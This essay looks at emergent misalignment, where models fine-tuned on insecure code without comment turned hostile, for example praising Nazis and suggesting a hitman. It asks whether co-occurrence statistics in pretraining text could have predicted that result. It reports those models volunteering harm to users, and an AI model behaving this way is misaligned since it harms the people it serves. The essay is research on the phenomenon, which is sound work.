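# Pretraining co-occurrence statistics as a null model for fine-tuning generalisation

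## What is surprising about narrow fine-tuning that changes a model broadly?

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful or hostile behaviour that appears in a language model after further training on a narrow dataset. In the best-known case, researchers trained a model to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then praised Nazis and suggested hiring a hitman when asked questions unrelated to code. One possible explanation, which would make this less surprising, is that flawed code and hostile talk already appear together in the web text the model first learned from. If so, anyone who had examined that text closely enough could have predicted the change.

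A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it better predicts the next token in a huge body of mostly web text. The result is a base model, which continues a text in whatever way the text so far makes likely, whether that text is a recipe or an argument on a forum. To make an assistant such as ChatGPT, developers train a base model further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, until it responds fairly reliably as a helpful and harmless character.

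Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a much smaller, chosen dataset. People use it to specialise a model. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* gives the example of finding diagnostic markers in radiology scans. The computer scientist Maarten Buyl told the magazine that pretraining and fine-tuning differ in scale by many orders of magnitude. We would therefore naturally expect a few thousand examples of one task to teach the model that task and leave the rest of its behaviour roughly unchanged.

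### The insecure-code experiment

Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, discovered the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe habits they picked up in training. One of its test models, which had learned to write insecure code, gave a score of 40 out of 100 when asked to rate its own alignment with human values. Jan Betley, a researcher on the project, then asked it open-ended questions to see whether the low score meant anything. Owain Evans, who directs the group, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that he was sceptical at first because the training might have broken the model and left it answering at random.

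The group released its results in February 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), a later account in Nature, describes the dataset of 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for code and the assistant replies with only code, which contains an undisclosed vulnerability. For example, one user wants a function that copies a file. The assistant's function copies it, then sets the permissions so that anyone with access to the machine can read, change or run the copy. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) described the user as a kind of novice who might go on to use the bad code.

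The researchers also removed hints from the examples. According to the *Peer Review File* that Nature published with the article, they deleted comments, inspected variable names and searched for security vocabulary. The words "exploit" and "kill" never occur in the dataset, and "payload" occurs five times, each time inside a function call. Menacing words therefore do not explain the connection between these examples and talk of Hitler.

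Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several OpenAI models, chiefly GPT-4o, and an open model from Alibaba Cloud, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. GPT-4o learned the task well, writing insecure code more than 80% of the time on coding prompts held back from training, which the original model rarely did. The researchers then asked eight free-form questions unrelated to programming, including what the model would do as ruler of the world, which historical figures it would invite to dinner, and what a user should do if she is bored or has had enough of her husband. They sampled many answers to each question, using a setting that allowed the answers to vary.

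A second model, ordinary GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and, separately, for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence, according to *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), which took these thresholds from this work for its replication. The coherence condition is meant to address Evans's early worry by excluding alarming gibberish from a broken model. The misalignment rate is the share of sampled answers that meet both conditions.

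Betley and colleagues report a misalignment rate of 20% for the fine-tuned GPT-4o, against 0% for the original. The 20% comes from eight selected questions, weighted towards those that brought out the bad behaviour. On a larger set of 48 questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was 5.9%. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50% on the selected questions, while the smaller GPT-4o mini showed almost no misalignment unless the question called for an answer in the form of code. The fine-tuned GPT-4o was also inconsistent. When asked about the dinner party, it sometimes listed leading Nazis and quite often listed Gandhi and Martin Luther King. The same training on secure code produced next to no misalignment.

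After the same fine-tuning, the base version of the Qwen model, which had never had assistant training, also gave misaligned answers, and at a higher rate than the assistant version under the same test. The base model answered everything with code, so the questions had to be placed inside a template for a web application, where it is harder to distinguish insecure code from hostile text. One answer, for example, was a line of script that pops up the message "join my cult". Still, the result makes it hard to attribute the misalignment entirely to assistant training, and pretraining becomes the obvious place to look.

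### Who expected it

Truthful AI surveyed AI researchers, including safety researchers, who had not seen the findings. Respondents rated how surprising they would find each result in a long list that mixed the real results with other plausible ones. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *On Emergent Misalignment*, a blog post that collects early reactions, quotes Evans's summary that respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the anti-human sentiment. The survey is much better evidence than recollection, but it is still limited evidence. Evans called it "a little survey" in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, and a rating of surprise is less precise than a forecast of how often a model will do something.

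Many people said afterwards that they had expected the result. Mowshowitz did not believe most of them, but his post includes some more careful and informative reactions. One commentator had expected a general loss of ability together with some narrow hacker habits, such as offering to break into systems when a user wanted help with server code. Another had predicted that disturbing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, and was still surprised. Informed people therefore expected some spread, but not that it would go so far beyond code or so consistently towards villainy. An expert quoted in the Science Media Centre's *"Bad behaviour" begets "bad behaviour" in AI* made a similar distinction, finding it unsurprising that fine-tuning can make a model behave dangerously but surprising that a model that learns to write insecure code becomes murderous and homophobic.

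Nature's first referee found the step from insecure code to misanthropy "very surprising, since they appear on the surface to be very different", according to the *Peer Review File*. The second referee was not surprised. Earlier work had found a single direction in a model's internal activity that governs whether it refuses harmful requests, and this referee thought that fine-tuning that removes refusal in one domain should remove it everywhere. Betley and colleagues replied that their model had not unlearned refusal. It still turned down most harmful requests, and it volunteered harm to users who had asked for nothing of the kind. That reply seems right, and it answers the second referee's argument. The first referee's reason for surprise still stands, with the important qualifier that the two things look different *on the surface*.

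### The reply from web text

A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post suggested that insecure code and hateful text may appear in the same places online. If insecure code, hacks and exploits are discussed mostly on dark-web forums and in the seedier threads of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for abuse, then a model would have seen insecure code alongside a great deal of hateful text. Training it to produce the first would also lead it to produce the second. The commenter concluded that the fine-tuned models were not misaligned; they were "completely aligned, but to dark web hacker trolls". The commenter proposed removing such material from the training data.

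This claim is about co-occurrence, the appearance of two words, topics or traits in the same unit of text. The unit can be a window of a few words, a document or a whole website. A thread about a software exploit and a racist thread on the same message board co-occur at the level of the site, but may never appear in the same document. The commenter's argument requires only site-level co-occurrence, provided that a model in pretraining can detect signs of which site a text comes from.

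Mowshowitz's post quotes a related idea from the writer Ben Hoffman, who attributed the link to motives instead of places. Some bad code comes from honest error, which should have no particular connection with cruelty. But Hoffman suggested that most of the bad code and bad behaviour in the text corpus might come from "a shared cause, a motive to mess ...". He added that people use the same words of approval and disapproval for code as for conduct, which would link the two even in civil writing.

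Both versions depend on how much of the insecure code on the web comes from hostile people or hostile places, and how much comes from beginners, hurried professionals and old tutorials. Neither writer had measured this. If the careless share is large, insecure code alone is weak evidence of its author's character. A second difficulty is that forum posts about exploits usually name the flaw, since it is their subject, while the fine-tuning examples hide it inside a courteous answer to a novice. Text like that may be rare on hacker forums and elsewhere.

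### Surprise and prediction

To test the reply from web text, we have to treat it as a null model, which is a simple account of what result to expect if nothing new is going on. We can then compare a surprising result with that expectation. For example, if birthdays fall independently and evenly over the year, the chance that at least two pupils in a class of 30 share a birthday is about 70%. Most people find such a match remarkable, but it needs no special explanation. Six matching pairs would need one, because under the same assumption we would expect about one pair.

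For fine-tuning, the null model is that training on one trait moves other traits about as far as their association with it in the pretraining text would suggest, though quantifying "about as far" is a separate problem. If training a model on insecure code makes it no more hostile than this predicts, the hostility is no more surprising than the single shared birthday. People would then have been astonished because they didn't know how closely the text associates the two.

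"Surprising to experts" and "not predictable from the corpus" are therefore different claims. The survey measured what some researchers found plausible in early 2025, and they were relying on intuition, without data on how often insecure code appears alongside hatred on the web. Their surprise is decent evidence that the result did not follow from anything the field then understood, but very weak evidence that it could not be predicted from the corpus.

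The broad change astonished experts, but a good part of its pattern could be predicted from the models before the harmful fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took those original models and measured how far each test prompt lay, in the model's internal activity, from the average of the fine-tuning prompts. Closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models without the fine-tuning. The −0.73 is somewhat inflated, because it was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and from whichever layer of the network gave the best fit. The distances also predict which prompts will be most affected, not whether hostility will appear at all. The result leaves open whether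 the pattern could have been predicted from the pretraining text, since internal activity is not a count of anything in the corpus.

A plausible story about web text, told after the result, does not show that the result was predictable. If the fine-tuned model had become clumsy and apologetic instead, someone could have pointed to beginners' forums, where insecure code is also likely to appear. An explanation that fits both outcomes equally well did not predict the one that happened. The same doubt applies in part to Evans's own account, which also argues from web text. He told 80,000 Hours that an assistant that is malicious about Python but ethical about everything else would be a very weird personality, absent from the pretraining data, so training more easily produces an assistant that is bad all round. In the same interview, he said he knew of no theory that had predicted the result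 beforehand.

The second referee was not surprised by the result but had asked for the right check, which was whether we could learn anything from the pretraining data about how far the effect generalises. Betley and colleagues agreed that this was a great question but left it to future work because it would be a substantial project. Members of the team had already listed it in *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, posted in March 2025, along with the main practical obstacle. Tracing an effect back to particular pretraining documents requires a fully open model, one whose training text is public, and the effect was then strongest in GPT-4o, whose training text OpenAI has not released.

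## How do word and concept statistics in web text shape what a model learns?

The web-text explanation of emergent misalignment assumes that a model learns to associate things because they appear together in its training text. This idea long predates language models. The linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that we know a word by the company it keeps. For example, someone who reads that people pour slivovitz, sip it and toast with it can guess that it is an alcoholic drink without seeing a definition. Linguists call this approach distributional semantics. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, so the contexts a word appears in are rough evidence of what it means.

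### From counts to meanings

Latent semantic analysis starts with a table that has a row for each word and a column for each passage of text. Each cell records how often the word occurs in the passage. A standard matrix method then compresses the table into a few hundred dimensions while reproducing the original as closely as possible. In 1997, Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais proposed the method as a model of how people learn vocabulary. They applied it to an encyclopedia and then tested it on synonym questions from an English test for foreign students. It got about 64% right, roughly the average for applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries.

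The compression does more than save space, because it links words that never appear together. Suppose one passage contains "physician" and "patient", and another contains "doctor" and "patient". Now compress the table to a single dimension, so that every row has to be a multiple of one shared pattern. The closest fit is as follows:

| Word | Passage 1, before | Passage 2, before | Passage 1, after | Passage 2, after |
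|---|---|---|---|---|
| physician | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| doctor | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| patient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Compression makes the rows for "physician" and "doctor" identical only because both words appear with "patient". The rows had nothing in common before. This is an indirect association, a link between two items that rarely appear together but both appear with a third. Landauer and Dumais estimated that about three-quarters of the vocabulary knowledge their method gained from a passage concerned words that were not in the passage.

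Indirect association makes the web-text explanation more plausible but harder to test. Even if insecure code and hatred almost never appear in the same document, a model could still connect them because both appear near discussions of cybercrime. A low count of shared documents would therefore not refute the explanation.

Google researchers brought neural networks into this line of work when they released word2vec in 2013. Its best-known version is trained to distinguish real pairs of neighbouring words from fake ones. For each real pair, the training procedure adds *k* fakes, each made by replacing the neighbour with a word drawn at random from the corpus. Each word has two vectors (lists of numbers), one for its role as the main word and one for its role as a neighbour. Training adjusts the vectors so that multiplying the main word's vector by the neighbour's gives a high score for real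 pairs and a low score for fakes.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what these scores converge to. The best score for a pair is the logarithm of how often it turns up as a real pair divided by how often it turns up as a fake. Random drawing produces each fake at *k* times the rate at which the two words would meet by chance. The result is

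$$\vec{w}\cdot\vec{c} = \mathrm{PMI}(w,c) - \log k$$

where PMI, pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of how many times more often two words appear together than chance would give. Word2vec never builds a table of PMI values, but its two sets of vectors multiply out to an approximation of one, shifted by a constant. This is what it means to say that the method implicitly factorises a PMI matrix. The match is exact only if the vectors are long enough to fit every pair separately. In practice they are much shorter, so the same sort of compression takes place as in latent semantic analysis.

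So a network trained only to make predictions ended up storing co-occurrence statistics. Nobody has a comparably simple equation for a modern language model, which takes account of word order and thousands of preceding words. Researchers have therefore had to test by experiment whether counts still predict what such a model does.

### Counts and correct answers

Many of the early experiments used GPT-J and its training data, the Pile. GPT-J is a model from the research group EleutherAI with 6 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). The Pile is a public 800-gigabyte collection of mostly English text.

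In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J arithmetic questions and compared its accuracy with how often the numbers appear in the Pile. With two worked examples in the prompt, it answered 35.9% of multiplication questions correctly. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of first numbers than for the least frequent tenth. For addition, where it got 88.2% right, the gap was 16.8 points. Even the rare numbers appear millions of times in the Pile, so the model had ample exposure to them. One conversion task, from decades to years, showed no gap once the prompt held eight examples, probably because the model only had to append a zero.

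Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, and frequency is confounded with difficulty, because frequent numbers tend to be small or round and therefore easier to multiply. The result also comes from small models of that period, and today's leading models have no trouble with two-digit multiplication.

The evidence on factual recall is stronger. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) used software that recognises different names for the same person or place to count the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. On a set of trivia questions, the accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of such documents went from 10 to 10,000. The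 counts are noisy, because only 33% of the 300 matched documents that the researchers read contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether the joint count explained accuracy better than separate counts of the subject and answer. The number of documents that mention only the question's subject, or only its answer, also correlated with accuracy. But among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, these single counts no longer predicted accuracy. A name's marginal frequency, which is how often it appears regardless of what appears with it, therefore could not substitute for co-occurrence in these questions.

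To test whether questions about rare facts are just harder, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice. The second time, they left out the documents relevant to a sample of the questions, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and barely changed on those that had few. The second model also trained for fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, but that would not easily explain why accuracy fell more on questions with more deleted documents. This is good evidence that training on the relevant documents causes a model to recall the facts.

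Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested how well co-occurrence counts could answer factual questions without a language model. For each subject, they ranked the possible answers by how many documents in the Pile contain both the subject and the answer. When they restricted the candidates to answers that fit the type of question, the top-ranked candidate was correct about 60% of the time, roughly matching GPT-J's accuracy.

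Co-occurrence counts also explain some of GPT-J's mistakes. It gave Tim Mitchell's birthplace as London, which appears with his name in 246 documents, instead of Detroit, which appears with it in 19. In 38% of its errors, the wrong answer shared more documents with the subject than the right answer did. That figure rises to 95% for the rarest facts, but this is partly because nearly any wrong answer will appear with the subject more often than a right answer that almost never does.

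Kang and Choi also fine-tuned the models on 70% of the facts and tested them on the rest, which is the part of their study closest to emergent misalignment. Accuracy improved a great deal, but it was still lower for facts with rare pairs, even among facts the models had just seen in fine-tuning. A few passes over a small dataset evidently do not remove the influence of pretraining counts.

The same correlation appeared in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their training data is undisclosed, so the Pile, an open body of text, was searched instead as a proxy corpus. For facts, this substitution seems reasonable. Kandpal and colleagues compared the number of relevant documents per question across five corpora and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so a fact that is common in one large body of English text is usually common in the others. This may not hold for other statistics, such as what kinds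 of text appear near insecure code, which may depend heavily on which forums a corpus includes.

### Skills and internal structure

Counts do not predict every ability equally well. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) paired phrases from questions with phrases of related meaning from their answers. For each pair, they divided the number of Pile documents containing both phrases by the number of occurrences of the question phrase. This gives a crude estimate of how likely the answer phrase is given the question phrase. They define "distributional memorization" as the rank correlation between these estimates and the probabilities that Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, assigned to the answer phrases.

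It was above 0.35 for trivia questions and above 0.25 for the knowledge-heavy part of MMLU, a broad exam-style test. It was not statistically significant for translation or grade-school mathematics problems. We can conclude little from the mathematics result, because Pythia solved fewer than 5% of the problems. OLMo, another family of open models, also showed no significant effect, but its 7-billion-parameter version solved only about 3%.

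Translation scores rose with the number of matching phrase pairs in the corpus, so relevant text helped. But the model's probabilities did not follow the corpus probabilities, and larger models produced more phrase pairs that appear nowhere in the Pile. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models were transferring translation skill between languages. So even where training text clearly contributes to an ability, counts may be a poor guide to the model's output. If turning hostile after training on insecure code is more like applying a skill than recalling a fact, we should expect counts to predict it badly.

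Co-occurrence is also related to how a model stores facts. For some relations, such as which instrument a musician plays, one fixed linear calculation turns the model's internal vector for any subject into the vector for the right answer. It leads from Miles Davis to the trumpet and from Cat Stevens to the guitar. For other relations, no such calculation works well. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) investigated why relations differ in this way, using 24 factual relations and several snapshots of the OLMo models taken during pretraining.

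Each relation's score was how often editing the subject's vector with the linear calculation switched the model's answer to the intended one. This score correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and answers appear together in the training text, compared with 0.66 for subjects alone and 0.59 for answers alone. Scores were consistently high once the average subject-answer pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. Whether a model reached its threshold early or late in pretraining made no difference.

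In one exception, the larger OLMo named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although the average star and constellation shared only about 21 stretches of training text and the linear calculation worked in only 44% of cases. Using measurements of the model's internal structure, Merullo and colleagues could estimate how often an answer appears in the corpus to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, but their estimates of joint appearances were barely better than guessing the average. Researchers therefore cannot yet recover co-occurrence counts by inspecting a model whose training text is secret.

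### Vocabulary and grammar

Two studies from 2026 extend this work beyond facts. The first concerns marginal frequencies. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) measured how well the vocabulary of a training corpus matches that of a test:

$$\mathrm{UCE} = -\sum_w Q(w)\log_2 P(w)$$

Here *Q(w)* is the share of words in the test that are *w*, and *P(w)* is the same share for the corpus. The measure, unigram cross-entropy, is low when the test's words are common in the corpus. It ignores word order and which words appear together.

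The researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch on four corpora and tested them on ten benchmarks without any worked examples. Accuracy was higher when the corpus vocabulary matched the benchmarks more closely. Since corpora differ in many ways besides vocabulary, the researchers then varied the match within a single corpus. They ranked the documents by how much each improved the match with seven chosen tests, kept the top 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, and trained a model with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens from each selection. On DCLM, a web corpus, accuracy on the seven tests rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit of improvement in the match, with a correlation of −0.997. On a second corpus, the gain was about 8 points per bit.

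That correlation is limited evidence because it rests on only five points, each an average over three training runs. Still, the gain was specific, since accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend. Removing documents that overlapped with the tests left most of the gain, so leaked answers do not explain it. It is unclear whether the words themselves matter, because documents that share a test's vocabulary probably also share its subjects and style. The measure also failed to predict which corpus would do best on tests of grammar, arithmetic or languages other than English.

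The second study is about grammar, and joint counts again beat marginal ones. English speakers say "she gave the library the books" but reject "she donated the library the books", preferring "she donated the books to the library". Nobody teaches children a list of verbs like "donate". Statistical preemption holds that people learn to reject the odd form because they keep hearing a different form where it could have appeared. A rival theory, entrenchment, holds that hearing a verb often in any construction makes people reluctant to use it in new ones.

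Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, tested the two theories on 14 base models with 120 combinations of verbs and constructions. They measured how much less probable the odd form was than the usual one under each model, in bits per word. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, the difference averaged 2.41 bits for verbs that strongly favour one form and 0.33 bits for verbs that take both about equally. Across 80 verbs, the difference correlated with human judgments at 0.79. Its partial correlation with how strongly a verb favours its usual form in the corpus was 0.72, controlling for the verb's overall frequency. Its partial correlation with overall frequency, controlling for that preference, was 0.24.

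Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, on sentences built around ten of the verbs. Tripling the frequency of the usual form widened the difference by 0.73 bits, while tripling the frequency of the odd form narrowed it by only 0.29 bits. They take this asymmetry as support for preemption, but acknowledge that it could also be because the pretraining text already favoured the usual form, so that fine-tuning on the usual form went with an existing preference and fine-tuning on the odd form went against it. If that second explanation is right, pretraining statistics affect how much the same amount of fine-tuning can change a model.

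### From words and facts to traits

This evidence makes it reasonable to look to web text for an explanation of emergent misalignment, but almost none of it comes from experiments that trained one trait and measured another, as the insecure-code experiment did. Razeghi, Kandpal, Wang and Merullo and their colleagues did not themselves fine-tune models to teach a new behaviour. Kim and colleagues say that a separate study is needed to test whether their effect survives fine-tuning. Kang and Choi fine-tuned models on facts and then tested them on more facts of the same kind.

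The closest thing to a test of transfer is a side check by Guo and colleagues. After fine-tuning on the target verbs, they found an average change of 0.02 bits for verbs outside the target set, which was indistinguishable from zero. Verbs of giving and telling appear in similar contexts, so a crude association account would probably have predicted some effect on the other verbs. This is weak evidence, though, because it is one check on a tiny, old model, and a verb's grammar is very different from a model's character.

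Fine-tuning data can also introduce new associations. Zhang, Li and Wu argue in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that models fine-tuned on a limited amount of text tend to learn which words appear together instead of the facts the text states. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on about 21,600 synthetic examples in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 92% of the facts correctly when the pattern matched the subject area, and 51% when the pattern came from another area. The researchers built the link between pattern and subject area into the fine-tuning set, so searching the pretraining corpus would not have revealed it.

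Another difference is that software can find names like "Dante" and "Florence" in a document, while hostility and carelessness about security have no single name to search for. Merullo and colleagues left these looser associations out of their study. They note that models associate pilots with men, but that "pilot" does not lead to the word "man" in the way that "France" leads to "Paris".

Finally, the studies of recall predict a model's level of accuracy on a fact from how often the fact appears, whereas emergent misalignment is a change in behaviour. Even a perfect count of the documents that contain both insecure code and hostile talk would not be enough to predict how much more hostile 6,000 coding examples should make a model. We would also need a rule that converts an association in the corpus into an expected shift in behaviour.

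## How can the hypothesis be stated so that it predicts a number?

To predict a number, the hypothesis needs a measure of how strongly two traits go together in the corpus and an account of how a few thousand fine-tuning examples should act on that association. The measure takes only simple arithmetic, but the account is harder to give because its most natural version predicts a much larger change than the insecure-code experiment produced.

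### Measuring an association

Imagine a corpus of 1,000,000 documents, where 2,000 contain trait A, such as insecure code, and 10,000 contain trait B, such as hostile talk. Deciding whether a document contains a trait is error-prone, but here we treat the counts as exact. If the two traits were unrelated, hostile talk would appear in about 1% of the insecure-code documents, the same rate as in the whole corpus, so about 20 documents would contain both. Suppose 60 actually do.

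Lift is the observed number of joint appearances divided by the number expected by chance:

$$\mathrm{lift}(A,B)=\frac{P(A,B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}=\frac{60}{20}=3$$

The PMI that word2vec stores is the logarithm of the lift. Here the lift is 3, so the PMI is about 1.58 bits. A PMI of zero means that the two traits occur together exactly as often as expected by chance, and a negative PMI means that they occur together less often. Even with a lift of 3, 97% of the documents with insecure code in this corpus contain no hostile talk.

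We can also compare the documents that contain hostile talk with those that don't. Insecure code appears in 60 of the 10,000 hostile documents (0.6%) and in 1,940 of the 990,000 others (about 0.196%), a ratio of about 3.06. This is slightly more than the lift, which compares hostile documents with all documents, including the hostile ones. When both traits are rare, the two figures are nearly the same.

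The 3.06 is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. If we pick a document at random, the odds that it is hostile are 1 to 99. If we then find insecure code in it, we multiply those odds by 3.06, and the probability rises from 1% to 3%.

### From an association to a change in behaviour

The latent-source model turns this ratio into a prediction about fine-tuning. It assumes that each text comes from a hidden kind of author or source, such as a careful professional, a beginner or a malicious hacker. Predicting the next token well depends partly on identifying the source from the text so far. Fine-tuning examples then act as evidence about which source to imitate. If *M* is the malicious source and each of *n* examples is *r* times as probable from *M* as from the other sources, Bayes' rule gives

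$$\log\frac{P(M\mid \text{examples})}{1-P(M\mid \text{examples})}=\log\frac{P(M)}{1-P(M)}+n\log r$$

The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, or how probable the malicious source was before fine-tuning. Every example adds the same amount to it.

Suppose the prior probability is 0.001 and the ratio is 10. The odds start at 1 to 999. Three examples multiply them by 1,000, which brings the probability to about one half, and six examples bring it to about 99.9%. A weaker association delays this rise only slightly. With the 1% prior and the ratio of 3.06 from the invented corpus, the probability is just under one half after four examples and about 99.9% after ten.

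So under the simplest corpus explanation, 6,000 examples should produce near-total change. If the malicious source is nearly always hostile, nearly every answer should be misaligned. But Betley and colleagues found misalignment rates of only 20% on their selected questions and 5.9% on the larger set. The explanation correctly predicts that some hostility will appear but greatly overestimates how much.

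Near-total change does happen in small artificial settings. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) trained small networks from scratch on equal amounts of text from five artificial sources. They put examples from one source into the prompt and fitted a version of the formula to the results. The fitted priors were roughly equal, matching the corpus. When they fine-tuned the networks on a single source, the fitted prior shifted abruptly to that source once the fine-tuning set was large enough. However, the fine-tuning text in that experiment came from one of the sources in the corpus, which may not be true of the insecure-code examples.

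For real language models, the best evidence for the formula concerns examples in the prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave an 8-billion-parameter assistant from Meta's Llama family up to 128 questions with answers that a psychopath, a narcissist or one of three other characters would give. As the number of examples grew, the probability of an answer in character rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. The formula predicts this S-shape. But evidence accumulated more slowly than the number of examples, so the researchers replaced *n* log *r* with a discounted term:

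$$\text{log-odds}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here *N* is the number of examples, *b* is the prior log-odds, *γ* sets the weight of the evidence and *α* is the discount. If *α* is zero, every example counts in full. The complete version also has a term for steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the network's internal activity.

Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities on held-out data. The held-out data covered new steering strengths but no new characters. The researchers also estimated *b*, *γ* and *α* from the behaviour they were modelling. The result is good evidence for the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that anyone could have calculated the curve from web text.

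### A discount that fits anything

We can apply the same kind of discount to the insecure-code result. A rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. If each independent example multiplies the odds by 10, it takes about 2.4 examples to reach those odds from 1 to 999. The 6,000 examples in the dataset would therefore have to count as about 2.4 independent ones.

One way to achieve this is to count each example as 0.0004 of an example, much as Arora and colleagues multiply *n* by a fitted constant. Another is to raise the number of examples to a small power, about 0.1, in the manner of Bigelow and colleagues. Both fit the 20% exactly, but they predict very different rates for other dataset sizes:

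| Fine-tuning examples | No discount | Each counts as 0.0004 | Number raised to the power 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | about 100% | 1.6% | 15% |
| 6,000 | about 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 12,000 | about 100% | 98% | 27% |

The available evidence on dataset size fits neither discount. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and found a misalignment rate of about 45%. A random 5% of the examples, roughly 300, gave a slightly higher rate than the full set. If we keep the same prior and ratio and tune each discount to match the 45% for the full set, the predicted rates for 300 examples are about 0.1% and 9%.

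Paulo and colleagues' results also conflict with the idea that the effects of examples simply add up. They estimated how much each example contributed to harmful answers, removed the least influential fifth and retrained the model. The misalignment rate rose to almost 55%, whether or not they repeated other examples to keep the amount of training constant. Under the formula, removing examples can raise the odds of a malicious source only if those examples were evidence against one. But training on the least influential examples alone still made the model misaligned. The rate seems to behave more like an average over the examples than a sum.

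A plateau makes more sense if the malicious source is hostile only some of the time. A troll who writes bad code might still answer four out of five questions about dinner guests politely. The probability of the malicious source could then be close to 100% while the misalignment rate stays at 20%, however many examples we add. To predict that rate, we would have to measure in the corpus how often such people are hostile when they talk about other things.

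The plateau might also occur if hopeless beginners and malicious hackers both write code like this every time. The examples would then rule out competent authors but not distinguish between the other two groups, so the rate would settle at the malicious share of those two groups. This explanation is fragile because both groups must be almost equally likely to produce each example. If malicious hackers were even 1% more likely to do so, 6,000 examples would multiply the odds of a malicious author by nearly 10<sup>26</sup>.

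Each of these repairs introduces a quantity that we can adjust after seeing the result. The discount shows the problem most clearly. A rate of 5.9% requires about 1.8 effective examples, and the 50% that GPT-4.1 reached requires 3.0. Some number of effective examples will fit any rate between the prior and 100%, so a single observed rate cannot refute the formula if we are free to choose the discount. The fitted discount is also not a fixed property of the training, because the 5.9% and the 20% come from the same fine-tuned GPT-4o answering different sets of questions.

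The way out is to apply one discount to many pairs of traits. Let *k* be the effective number of examples. The predicted change in trait B after training on trait A is then

$$\Delta\,\text{log-odds}(B)=k\log r(A,B)$$

Since *k* multiplies every prediction by the same factor, it cannot change their order. We can therefore test, without knowing *k*, whether the traits with the strongest associations in the corpus move each other the most. For rare traits, log *r* is close to the PMI, so the null model ranks the pairs by PMI.

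If the ranking holds, we can estimate *k* from the other pairs and use it to predict how much hostility insecure code should produce. Suppose *k* is 2 and the ratio for insecure code and hostility is 3. The odds of hostility would rise ninefold, from 1:999 to 9:999, a probability of about 0.9%. An observed rate of 20% would be far more than the null model predicts, so the surprise would be justified.

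### Would a missing transfer have counted against the theory?

The best-known version of the latent-source idea for AI assistants has no such numbers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, proposes that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about this character and makes versions of the Assistant that would have given the trained response more probable. To predict an example's effect, we should therefore ask what sort of character would give that response to that prompt.

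Someone who inserts vulnerabilities into code for no reason is less likely to be a competent, ethical assistant and more likely to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic, so the theory predicts that training on such code will strengthen those traits. Marks and colleagues also cite a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, claiming that the United States has 38 states. They write that the connection in both cases is that "a person who does one is more likely to do the other". This amounts to a claim that the lift is above 1, with people as the unit instead of documents, so it predicts the direction of the change but not its size.

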